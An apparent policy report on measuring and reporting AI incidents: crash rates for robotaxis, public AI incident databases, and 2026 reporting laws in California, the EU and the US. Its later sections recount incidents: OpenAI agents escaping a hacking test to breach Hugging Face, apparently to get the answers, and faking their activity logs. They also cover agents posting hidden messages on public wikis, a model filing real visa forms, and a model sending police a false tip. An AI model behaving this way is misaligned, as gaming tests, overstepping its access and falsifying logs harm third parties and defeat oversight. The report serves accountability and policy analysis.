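Reporting mileage need not be a heavy burden. NHTSA estimates that each crash report takes two hours of staff time, while a fleet operator could submit its monthly mileage as a single number. Carmakers would find it harder, because a car that sends no crash data usually sends no mileage either, but they could estimate mileage from a sample. One of Ford's data programmes collected information from a limited number of randomly selected cars. Such a sample would miss most crashes, but it could give a good estimate of the average miles driven with assistance.

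### Correcting the human crash rate

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, voluntarily publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crashes per mile from its federal reports and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers. The human figures usually come from police records, which are incomplete. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that damage only property are not reported to the police.

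Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo corrected for this in a peer-reviewed comparison published in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2024. It covered 7.14 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, up to October 2023. They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because both cars in a two-car collision contribute to the total mileage. Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was about 0.56 per million miles (four crashes), compared with a corrected human rate of 2.80.

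If police records contain only 68% of injury crashes, the corrected human rate of 2.80 was about 1.90 before correction (2.80 × 0.68). The table shows how the comparison changes with the share of injury crashes that police records miss.

| Share missing from police records | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 71% lower |
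| 20% | 2.38 | 76% lower |
| 32% (NHTSA's estimate) | 2.80 | 80% lower |
| 50% | 3.81 | 85% lower |

The correction therefore changes Waymo's advantage from 71% fewer injury crashes per mile to 80% fewer. Waymo had only four injury crashes, so chance matters more than the correction. The 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 0.15 to 1.4 injury crashes per million miles. A later study by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, so the advantage is very unlikely to be due to luck.

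For minor crashes, correcting for those missing from police records can reverse the comparison between robotaxis and human drivers. Suppose police records show four property-damage crashes per million miles for human drivers, and a robotaxi company reports six. The robotaxi crash rate appears to be 50% higher. If police records miss 60% of such crashes, the true human rate is ten, and the robotaxi rate is 40% lower.

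The correction has its own weaknesses. NHTSA's percentages are national, and drivers in San Francisco may report more or fewer crashes to the police than drivers elsewhere. Waymo may also miss an injury that someone notices only the next day. Waymo employees wrote the study, and while anyone can check the crash reports, the mileage figure comes from the company.

### Better data, worse record

Even with mileage data, comparisons between companies would be unfair if some learn of a larger share of their crashes than others. Suppose two carmakers each have customers who together drive a billion miles with assistance switched on and have 200 reportable crashes. The first company's cars transmit crash data automatically, so it learns of 190. The second relies on complaints, lawsuits and news stories, and learns of 40.

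| | Cars that send crash data | Cars that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with assistance on (millions) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reportable crashes | 200 | 200 |
| Case completeness | 95% | 20% |
| Crashes reported | 190 | 40 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The first company looks nearly five times as dangerous. Dividing by miles doesn't correct this, because mileage adjusts for exposure, not for missing cases. If the first company made its system twice as safe, it would still report 95 crashes, more than double its competitor's total. NHTSA warns users of its data about this problem.

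A fairer comparison would need an estimate of each company's case completeness. NHTSA could match the reports with police crash records by vehicle identification number, although police may not have noted whether the automation was on. Outside researchers can't easily do this because the public files omit the last six digits of the number. Since each report lists its source, they could instead limit the comparison to crashes reported through channels open to every company, such as complaints and news stories. But a company that already knows about a crash from its own data may not record a later complaint about it, so this method would tend to undercount crashes for companies with data links.

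Other AI companies also differ in how many incidents they can detect. A chatbot developer that scans conversations for signs of harm will find incidents that a competitor without scanning misses. A developer whose model runs on customers' own computers may receive no data. If regulators or journalists rank these companies by the number of incidents they report, a company can most easily improve its ranking by no longer looking for incidents.

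## Public AI incident databases built from news and volunteers

Most AI products have no equivalent of the crash-reporting order, so the main public record of AI harm comes from the news. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database by hand, while the OECD builds its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor with software that scans the news daily. Both can include failures that companies haven't noticed or reported, but usually only after a journalist has noticed and reported them.

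### A small group of volunteers

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Editors decide whether it describes a distinct incident and group articles about the same incident under one title. Few people submit anything. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors had sent the other 934. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents, although some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to find coverage in other languages.

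Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the database in May 2024, when it held 657 incidents. Four named people had submitted about half of them, and the most active had submitted 149, or 23%. Without that person's submissions, the count could have been nearly a quarter lower, even though the same incidents had occurred. The most common sources were The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times, so an incident covered only by a local paper in Peru or Vietnam was much less likely to be included.

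### Software that reads the news

The OECD's monitor starts from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model then discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event that looks like an incident is labelled a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. Finally, the software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a language model determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

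| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reports | Submissions, mostly of news articles | Automated news feed |
| Who decides what counts | Human editors | Language models |
| What counts | Harms and near harms | Incidents, with hazards as a separate category |
| Entries in Mengesha and colleagues (2026) | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Approximate growth | Just over 30 a month | 30 a day |

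The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has kept growing, from about 18,935 listed incidents and hazards on 12 November 2026 to about 19,533 on 2 December. It now adds roughly as many entries in a day as the AI Incident Database adds in a month.

Much of the gap between the two totals reflects a real difference in coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* combined both collections with the AIAAIC Repository, another hand-edited database of AI incidents and controversies. The researchers removed OECD entries that described no actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 (68%) appeared only in the OECD's monitor, so its worldwide news feed evidently finds many incidents that volunteers never come across.

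Six of the first 17 entries that the OECD listed for 1 December 2026 were hazards, and none of the six was a near miss. They included a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a collapse in asset prices, a credit rating agency's stress test, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. A regulator that wants to learn from near misses would find little of use in the hazard count.

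### The four-day window

The OECD's software adds new articles to an entry for four days after the event first appears in the feed. The OECD says later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. If a newspaper reports a death linked to a chatbot, the family sues three months later, and the company settles after a year, the monitor could record three incidents unless the comparison with existing entries links them. *Whose Risks Count?* treats later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident, so it would count one.

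The window inflates the count most for stories that stay in the news. It also shifts incidents to later years, since lawsuits filed in 2025 over deaths in 2024 can raise the 2025 count. Such duplicates help explain why the monitor's 77 matches for 2025 in the self-harm case yielded only three individual cases.

Entries can also duplicate an incident or combine unrelated events. On 1 December 2026, the OECD listed an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks. A second entry with the same date combined what appears to be the same breach with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network.

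The AI Incident Database avoids many of these duplicates because human editors group the articles, but the number of harms each entry covers varies enormously. Of the 12 entries that matched the self-harm question for 2025, six described individual people, three described safety tests of chatbots, and three described broader patterns. A language model estimated that the 12 entries together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these came from two entries, including one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

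### Estimating millions of conversations

With so few usable entries, Mengesha and colleagues had to build their self-harm estimates from other sources. They estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users were in the United States, then used shares of web traffic to scale that number up to all chatbots. OpenAI had stated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so the researchers applied that percentage to their estimate of all US chatbot users. They also used OpenAI's published rates of undesired responses in difficult conversations of this kind to estimate that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

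Adding up these figures by month gives the totals reported earlier, with use tripling and bad responses rising from 2.4 million to 4 million. Mengesha and colleagues call this trajectory "Mitigating", their term for growing use with falling harm per use. Their other categories are "Escalating", "Concentrating" (less use but more harm per use), "Receding" and "Unclassifiable".

The annual totals hide a sharp reversal. The table applies the same assumptions to single weeks, with the July figure interpolated.

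| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weekly chatbot users (millions) | 34 | about 165 | 243 |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 51,000 | 250,000 | 365,000 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Conversations with a bad response | 31,000 | 150,000 | 29,000 |

Bad responses rose about fivefold, then fell to slightly below their starting level even though use had grown sevenfold. Anyone who saw only the annual totals would conclude that the absolute amount of harm was still rising. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

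The estimate depends heavily on figures from OpenAI, but some errors in them would matter less than others. If the true share of users in distress were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, all the totals would double but the classification would stay the same. However, the calculation assumes that this share never changed, so the threefold growth in exposure comes entirely from user numbers. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots, exposure grew faster than the estimate suggests.

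Other companies' chatbots may also have improved less than ChatGPT. If they handled 35% of the conversations in 2025 and still responded badly in 60% of those, the total for 2025 would be about 5.1 million bad responses, or 43% of conversations, still well below the 60% assumed for 2024. The finding that harm per use fell therefore depends little on what other companies did, provided that OpenAI's figures are right. Those figures describe unusually difficult conversations, so the estimated number of bad responses in each year may be too high.

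The method works only with this kind of company data. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams with it, because attackers don't publish how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported.

### Correcting for delay and attention

News-based counts for recent months are too low because some incidents become public long after they happen. In the data behind *Whose Risks Count?*, the median delay between the start of the harm and the date a database gave for the incident was 117 days, among incidents with both dates known. A quarter of the delays were longer than 485 days.

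Abraham and colleagues correct for this with nowcasting, a technique that public health agencies use to estimate current cases from incomplete reports. They fit a curve to past delays to estimate what share of reports should have arrived by now. For self-driving cars, they estimate that about 59% of reports arrive within 30 days and 88% within a year. If the database holds six self-driving car incidents from a month ago, the corrected estimate is about ten (6 / 0.59). The correction accounts only for incidents that will eventually reach the database, and it assumes that future delays will resemble past ones.

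The effect of public attention on incident counts is harder to remove. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues measured attention by the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" and exposure by the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They used a statistical model to predict the number of incidents from these two measures, and treated the difference between the recorded and predicted numbers as a sign of changing risk. Recorded incidents surged in 2023, but this difference had already risen in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months.

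This adjustment could remove some of the harm from the data along with the publicity. If deepfake fraud doubles and frightened people search for "deepfake" more often, the model attributes part of the increase to attention. GitHub popularity is also a weak measure of exposure, since it reflects programmers' interest rather than the number of deepfakes people make. Abraham and colleagues found the same pattern under several settings, which suggests that the choice of settings did not produce it, but there is no official count of deepfakes to test it against.

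California's mandatory collision reports provide such a count for self-driving cars, and the approach failed when checked against them. Abraham and colleagues sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion", once using the AI Incident Database and once using the collision reports. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. They then read only the database's articles, with some knowledge of the industry, and identified Waymo's arrival on California's roads, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's withdrawal. This use of the data is more promising, but it was not a blind test because they already knew the history. It also tracked how widely companies were using the cars, not how dangerous the cars were.

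The OECD adjusts for media attention more simply, by also showing incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI news events. By that measure they have declined, even though they seem to be getting more media attention. The percentage accounts for overall growth in AI news, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. More articles about AI company stocks, for example, would lower the percentage without any reduction in harm. A similar problem affects the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which compares 14 themes by their share of coverage. A theme's share can fall while its own count rises, because another theme grows faster.

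### Who publishes

*The Agent Incident Registry* avoids some of these problems by using more than news reports. Its compilers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and academic papers, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records of failures involving AI agents. Each record needs a working link and a supporting quotation. The registry also separates actual harm from demonstrations that harm was possible.

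| How the failure became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by a researcher or company | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve actual harm, but this percentage depends on how much security researchers publish. If they had published twice as many vulnerabilities and demonstrations, with the same low share of harm, the figure would be about 24%, even though agents would have behaved the same in real use.

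Individual publishers also affect the figures. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, 24% involved actual harm. Leaving out the ten most frequent sources raises that to 40%. The registry's compilers therefore warn that "counts track who publishes", and that finding many duplicates doesn't reveal how many failures went undisclosed. They acknowledge a conflict of interest, since they work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, but their warning makes the data look less alarming.

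### Incidents that companies did not disclose

*Whose Risks Count?* provides the best evidence that public databases contain information companies don't volunteer. US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents involving such companies, the researchers checked whether the company's filings mentioned that type of risk, both before the incident and in the next filing after it.

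For half of the incidents, neither filing disclosed the type of risk involved. That share was 98% for harms to society, such as disinformation, and 33% for system failures, such as a car's software malfunctioning. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

These figures don't show that companies broke the law, because an incident can hurt many people without mattering to investors in a company as large as Alphabet. They don't measure how complete the databases are either, because the comparison starts from incidents already in a database. The sample is also unusual. Five companies account for 76% of it, and it excludes privately owned developers such as OpenAI. Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of incidents in the combined databases but only 8% of the sample, partly because the records of many scams and attacks don't identify the company whose AI the criminals used.

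### Which uses the counts can serve

These databases are most useful for finding out what can go wrong. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that without a shared record every product team starts from zero. *The Agent Incident Registry* compares its records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for AI agents, all of which involve an attacker. The registry contains 92 failures that happened without one, including agents that ran destructive commands on their own. A developer who relied on those tests alone would miss this kind of failure, and a few well-documented cases are enough to show that.

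The databases' independence is another strength, because waiting for companies and governments to cooperate would have left the public with very little. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that companies are reluctant to keep written accounts of harm because opposing lawyers could obtain them in a lawsuit. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would share their own incident records, but after eight years they largely have not.

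Defenders also say that a public count sets a lower bound on harm. Mengesha and colleagues accept this for most types of harm because they judge that underreporting outweighs any double counting. That is surely true of unfair credit decisions or bad advice from chatbots. It is less certain for fatal crashes, which nearly always make the news and may generate several entries each. A cautious researcher would count only confirmed individual cases. The lower bound can also be far too low to be useful, as in the self-harm case.

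Incident counts from these databases can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous unless we know how much AI is used and the share of incidents reaching the news stays steady. They are an even weaker basis for estimating totals or rates. Comparing the two main databases doesn't help, because they draw on much the same news.

Readers easily forget the limits of these databases. Abraham and colleagues describe an AI Incident Database blog post stating that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. McGregor lists the article among the database's achievements, while Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, cite it as a reason to take more care with such statements.

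A regulator can use these databases without relying on their totals. Abraham and colleagues suggest comparing the databases with the reports companies submit. If a developer did not report an incident that appeared in the news, the regulator can ask why, as NHTSA asked Tesla.

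## Reporting laws for AI developers and how they handled the incidents of 2026

In 2026, developers often had no legal duty to report AI incidents that were in the news. AI agents broke into other companies' systems and filed forms on a government website, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no breakout had clearly met the definition of a reportable incident in US state law.

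### Who has to report what

California was the first US state to pass a reporting law for AI developers, known as SB 53. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, it has already inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois. The European Union has separate rules for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The US federal government has no such law, but in October 2026 a presidential task force told AI developers to report incidents.

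| Rule | Who reports | Which events | How fast | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Four types of "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
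| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | State authorities | From the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority of the country concerned | Expected from 2 December 2027 |
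| US federal demand | AI companies | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Federal government | Announced October 2026; no statute behind it |

### California's four types of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above the computing threshold. Hospitals, banks and other companies that only use such models have no duty to report. Few companies must therefore report, but they account for a large share of AI use. Incidents involving a developer's smaller models are also exempt, though the law encourages developers to report them.

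A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

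A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

Only the fourth type can occur without harm. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and sold them, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under the first type until someone was hurt. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some types to events that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

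Only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can face that penalty. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. For a large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A carmaker that files its crash reports late can owe the federal government up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

A report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, so the state's record can go out of date, as crash reports can.

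### Two sets of rules in Europe

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. According to *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026), it covers any incident in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A credit-scoring model that discriminates against some applicants might therefore qualify, but it could be reported only if someone noticed the discrimination.

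The rules for high-risk systems would also require reports from deployers, the companies that use these systems. A deployer that identifies a serious incident would have to inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A regulator could compare deployers' reports with providers' reports to find gaps. It could not use them to estimate the total number of incidents, because the two lists would not be independent when providers learn of incidents from deployers. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, and they now start in December 2027 for the uses listed in an annex to the Act.

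The reporting duty on developers of general-purpose models is already in force. Most of the practical detail is in a code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025. Under the code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which should make companies more willing to report doubtful cases. The code also covers near misses, which the Act does not mention, but the duty to report applies only to serious incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, explains that companies must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable.

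EU fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, that would be $15 million, or 15 times California's maximum for one violation.

### The federal demand

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump created, wants companies to report far more than any of these laws require. It told companies to report and immediately remedy any "rogue behavior" by their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't itself fine a company that doesn't report. Companies may still comply, since the same government buys their products and decides whether to regulate them.

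The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, will build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

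The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the guidance's central term, "control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator had set. The term covers such events even if they affect nobody outside the company. It excludes attacks in which an outsider manipulates the agent, because the agent isn't the primary cause.

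The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It provides channels for companies to report both incidents and near misses to the three agencies. The guidance comes much closer than the state laws to providing what a regulator would need for early warning, but participation is voluntary, and the earlier railway example showed how few companies may join a voluntary scheme.

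### What the rules leave out

A count of reports is hard to interpret without nil returns (reports that no incidents occurred), usage data and some check on completeness. SB 53 requires none of these. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, argues that the state and EU rules also need to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

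| | California | EU, general-purpose models | US federal demand and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of a report | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Details of the incident and possible corrective measures | No fixed form yet; guidance recommends a root-cause analysis |
| What is published | A yearly summary without names; individual reports are exempt from the public records law | Developers need not routinely share lessons with the industry | Not settled |
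| Coverage | Developers above the computing threshold | Developers of the most powerful models | AI companies in general |
| Near misses | Only deception that shows higher catastrophic risk | Tracked under the code, but no separate duty to report them | Defined in the guidance; sharing is voluntary |
| Internal use | Covered if the incident is one of the four types | A gap, according to GovAI | Guidance covers training and evaluation |
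| Nil returns | None | None in Article 55 | Not settled |
| Exposure data | None | None in Article 55 | Not settled |
| Checks on completeness | No audit; employees and the public can report | No independent investigation required | Guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs |

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries needn't state how much a company uses its models or how many tests it runs, so they can't be used as a denominator for incident rates.

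SB 53 also lets anyone report a critical safety incident through the same state portal, and it legally protects certain employees who tell the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An incident reported by an outsider but not by the developer would reveal a gap in the developer's reporting. However, the Office of Emergency Services is required to review developers' reports, while reviewing the public's is optional.

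California law also lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to its own reporting rules. A developer can then comply with the federal rules instead, which don't have to require any report to California. If the largest developers switched, California's count could fall sharply with no change in the number of incidents, unless the federal government passed the reports on.

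### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without outside help. On 16 July, the company announced that an automated attacker had carried out more than 17,000 actions on its systems. Several days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack.

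The public therefore learned of the breach from Hugging Face, the victim, and its cause from OpenAI, the developer. If the agents had attacked a target with weaker monitoring, the victim might never have detected and disclosed the breach. Although Hugging Face noticed the attack, nobody there could have reported it as involving a particular company's AI until someone had traced it to OpenAI.

A senior official at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The table compares the breach with the four types of incident.

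| Type of incident | How the breach compares | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Requires death or injury, and nobody was hurt | No |
| Catastrophic harm | A cyberattack without human oversight is on the law's list, but the damage was far below the limits | No |
| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
| Deception of the developer | The agents faked parts of their own activity logs | Arguable |

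KQED attributes the result partly to the law excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. It applies only to the fourth type, and only to an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was instead testing whether its models could hack. A stronger argument against a duty to report is that the deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law doesn't specify how to measure that.

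The official spoke about two weeks before outside investigators published their findings, including the faked logs. A regulator that relies on a developer's first account may have to decide whether an incident was reportable before anyone knows what happened. The investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

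The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, since the office would gain little from a report on every stolen password, but an AI system attacking another company on its own is not a routine incident. SB 53 also says that prompt reports should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", and a rule that mostly applies after someone has been hurt is poorly suited to that purpose.

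Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. OpenAI had opposed both bills, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The governor's office replied to critics that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. The law does require a state department to recommend updates every year, but only to its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which was the obstacle in this case.

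### A report that Europe may not have required

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta consider the duty unclear because the breach caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and arguably caused no serious harm to property or fundamental rights. The European Commission says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the breach was reportable but that similar incidents in future may not be.

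The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The EU had a record of the incident, which California's rules did not require, but it lacked some of the information it wanted. In the terms used for other reporting systems, this was a complete case with incomplete fields. A low reporting threshold, or voluntary reporting of incidents below it, is of limited use if the regulator can't get the details.

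The same question arose over a second incident, in which OpenAI's agents posted messages to one another on several public websites, including a dormant German wiki, in the spring of 2026. OpenAI confirmed this in September, after Reuters reported it, and the European Commission then said OpenAI had filed a serious incident report. The Commission didn't say when it received the report or which article of the Act the report came under. Hennis finds it hard to fit the event into any of the four outcomes, since a few messages on an unused website fall far short of serious harm to property.

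OpenAI may have reported because it was under heavy public scrutiny by then and the code of practice had removed some of the legal risk. Those reasons could disappear. If companies report events below the threshold only when they expect journalists to find them, the number of EU reports will partly reflect press attention, as counts from news-based databases do.

### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted a real US government form on a State Department website during testing, when it was supposed to fill in a practice copy. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The incident caused almost no harm, and Anthropic itself reported it to the government.

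Nobody was hurt, so the applications meet none of California's first three definitions, and no deception of Anthropic that would meet the fourth has come to light. They don't obviously meet the EU's definition either. As Hoefer notes, they do resemble a control incident under the federal guidance, but the agencies published that guidance after Anthropic's disclosure. According to Gold, this incident prompted the task force's demand for reports. That demand was the most sweeping of the year, although no developer-reporting law clearly covered the incident.

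Depending on its counting rules, a register could record the applications as one incident with a single cause, as two because they occurred in two separate months, or as 20.

Anthropic disclosed another incident in which the main problem was late detection. In July, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Even if the incident had been reportable in California, the state's 15-day deadline would have started only when Anthropic discovered it. If a company takes 60 days to notice an incident and then uses all the time the law allows, a 15-day deadline means the regulator hears after 75 days. New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline of 72 hours. If that deadline also runs from discovery, the regulator would hear after 63 days, because the shorter deadline does not reduce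 the 60 days before discovery.

### How the year's incidents became known

The Hugging Face breach became public within days, but several other incidents took weeks or months.

| Incident | How the news came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced an attack; OpenAI identified its models | Days |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | Reuters reported it | OpenAI officials had known for weeks |
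| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI emailed a general government inbox | A month after OpenAI discovered it |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside laboratory's test | *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment | Nearly two months |
| Anthropic model submits visa applications | Anthropic disclosed it | Submissions in May and August, disclosure in October |
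| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | Anthropic told the police | About two months to detect |

GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that their agents had breached, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. Mandatory reporting was not the main source of public knowledge about these incidents, though regulators may have received confidential reports of others.

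These six incidents can't be used to compare the companies. In July, KQED observed that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among frontier developers, had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped its limits, and that the lack of disclosures from the others didn't mean they had had no incidents. By the end of November, incidents involving models from Google and Meta were also public.

Other US laws covered only incidents with certain consequences. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain types of personal data are exposed. Most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data, according to Fischer and Presta, so data-breach laws would usually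 not have covered them either.

### Proposals in Congress and Australia

A bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. A separate Senate proposal would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions. Neither proposal has become law. The Australian government, which only heard about the breach of its Medicare portal after a month, has proposed its own standards. OpenAI apologised for the delay and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

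The early-warning bill would change what companies must report much more than the state laws do, because it wouldn't require an injury. It would also make the number of reports depend more on how closely each company reads its agents' logs.

### The first official summary

California's first official summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists it as an annual report from the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to the legislature, and SB 53 requires the office to send it to the governor too. It will contain anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents that the office has reviewed. The Attorney General must begin publishing a separate yearly summary of employees' reports on the same date. Cal OES's web page for the reporting portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration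 Center*, explains what developers and the public can submit but doesn't give the number of reports received.

A first summary with no incidents could mean that none met the definition, which would fit what officials said about the Hugging Face breach. It could also mean that developers missed incidents or didn't report the ones they noticed. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Nil returns would at least show which developers claimed to have nothing to report.

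A small positive number would also be hard to interpret. If the summary showed three incidents without naming the developers, a reader couldn't tell whether they came from one company or three. If the legislature later lowered the threshold to include events like the Hugging Face breach, the count could rise from three to 30 the next year even if AI agents behaved better. The office would therefore need to keep publishing the count under the old definition too.

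## What a rule on AI developers' reports would have to specify

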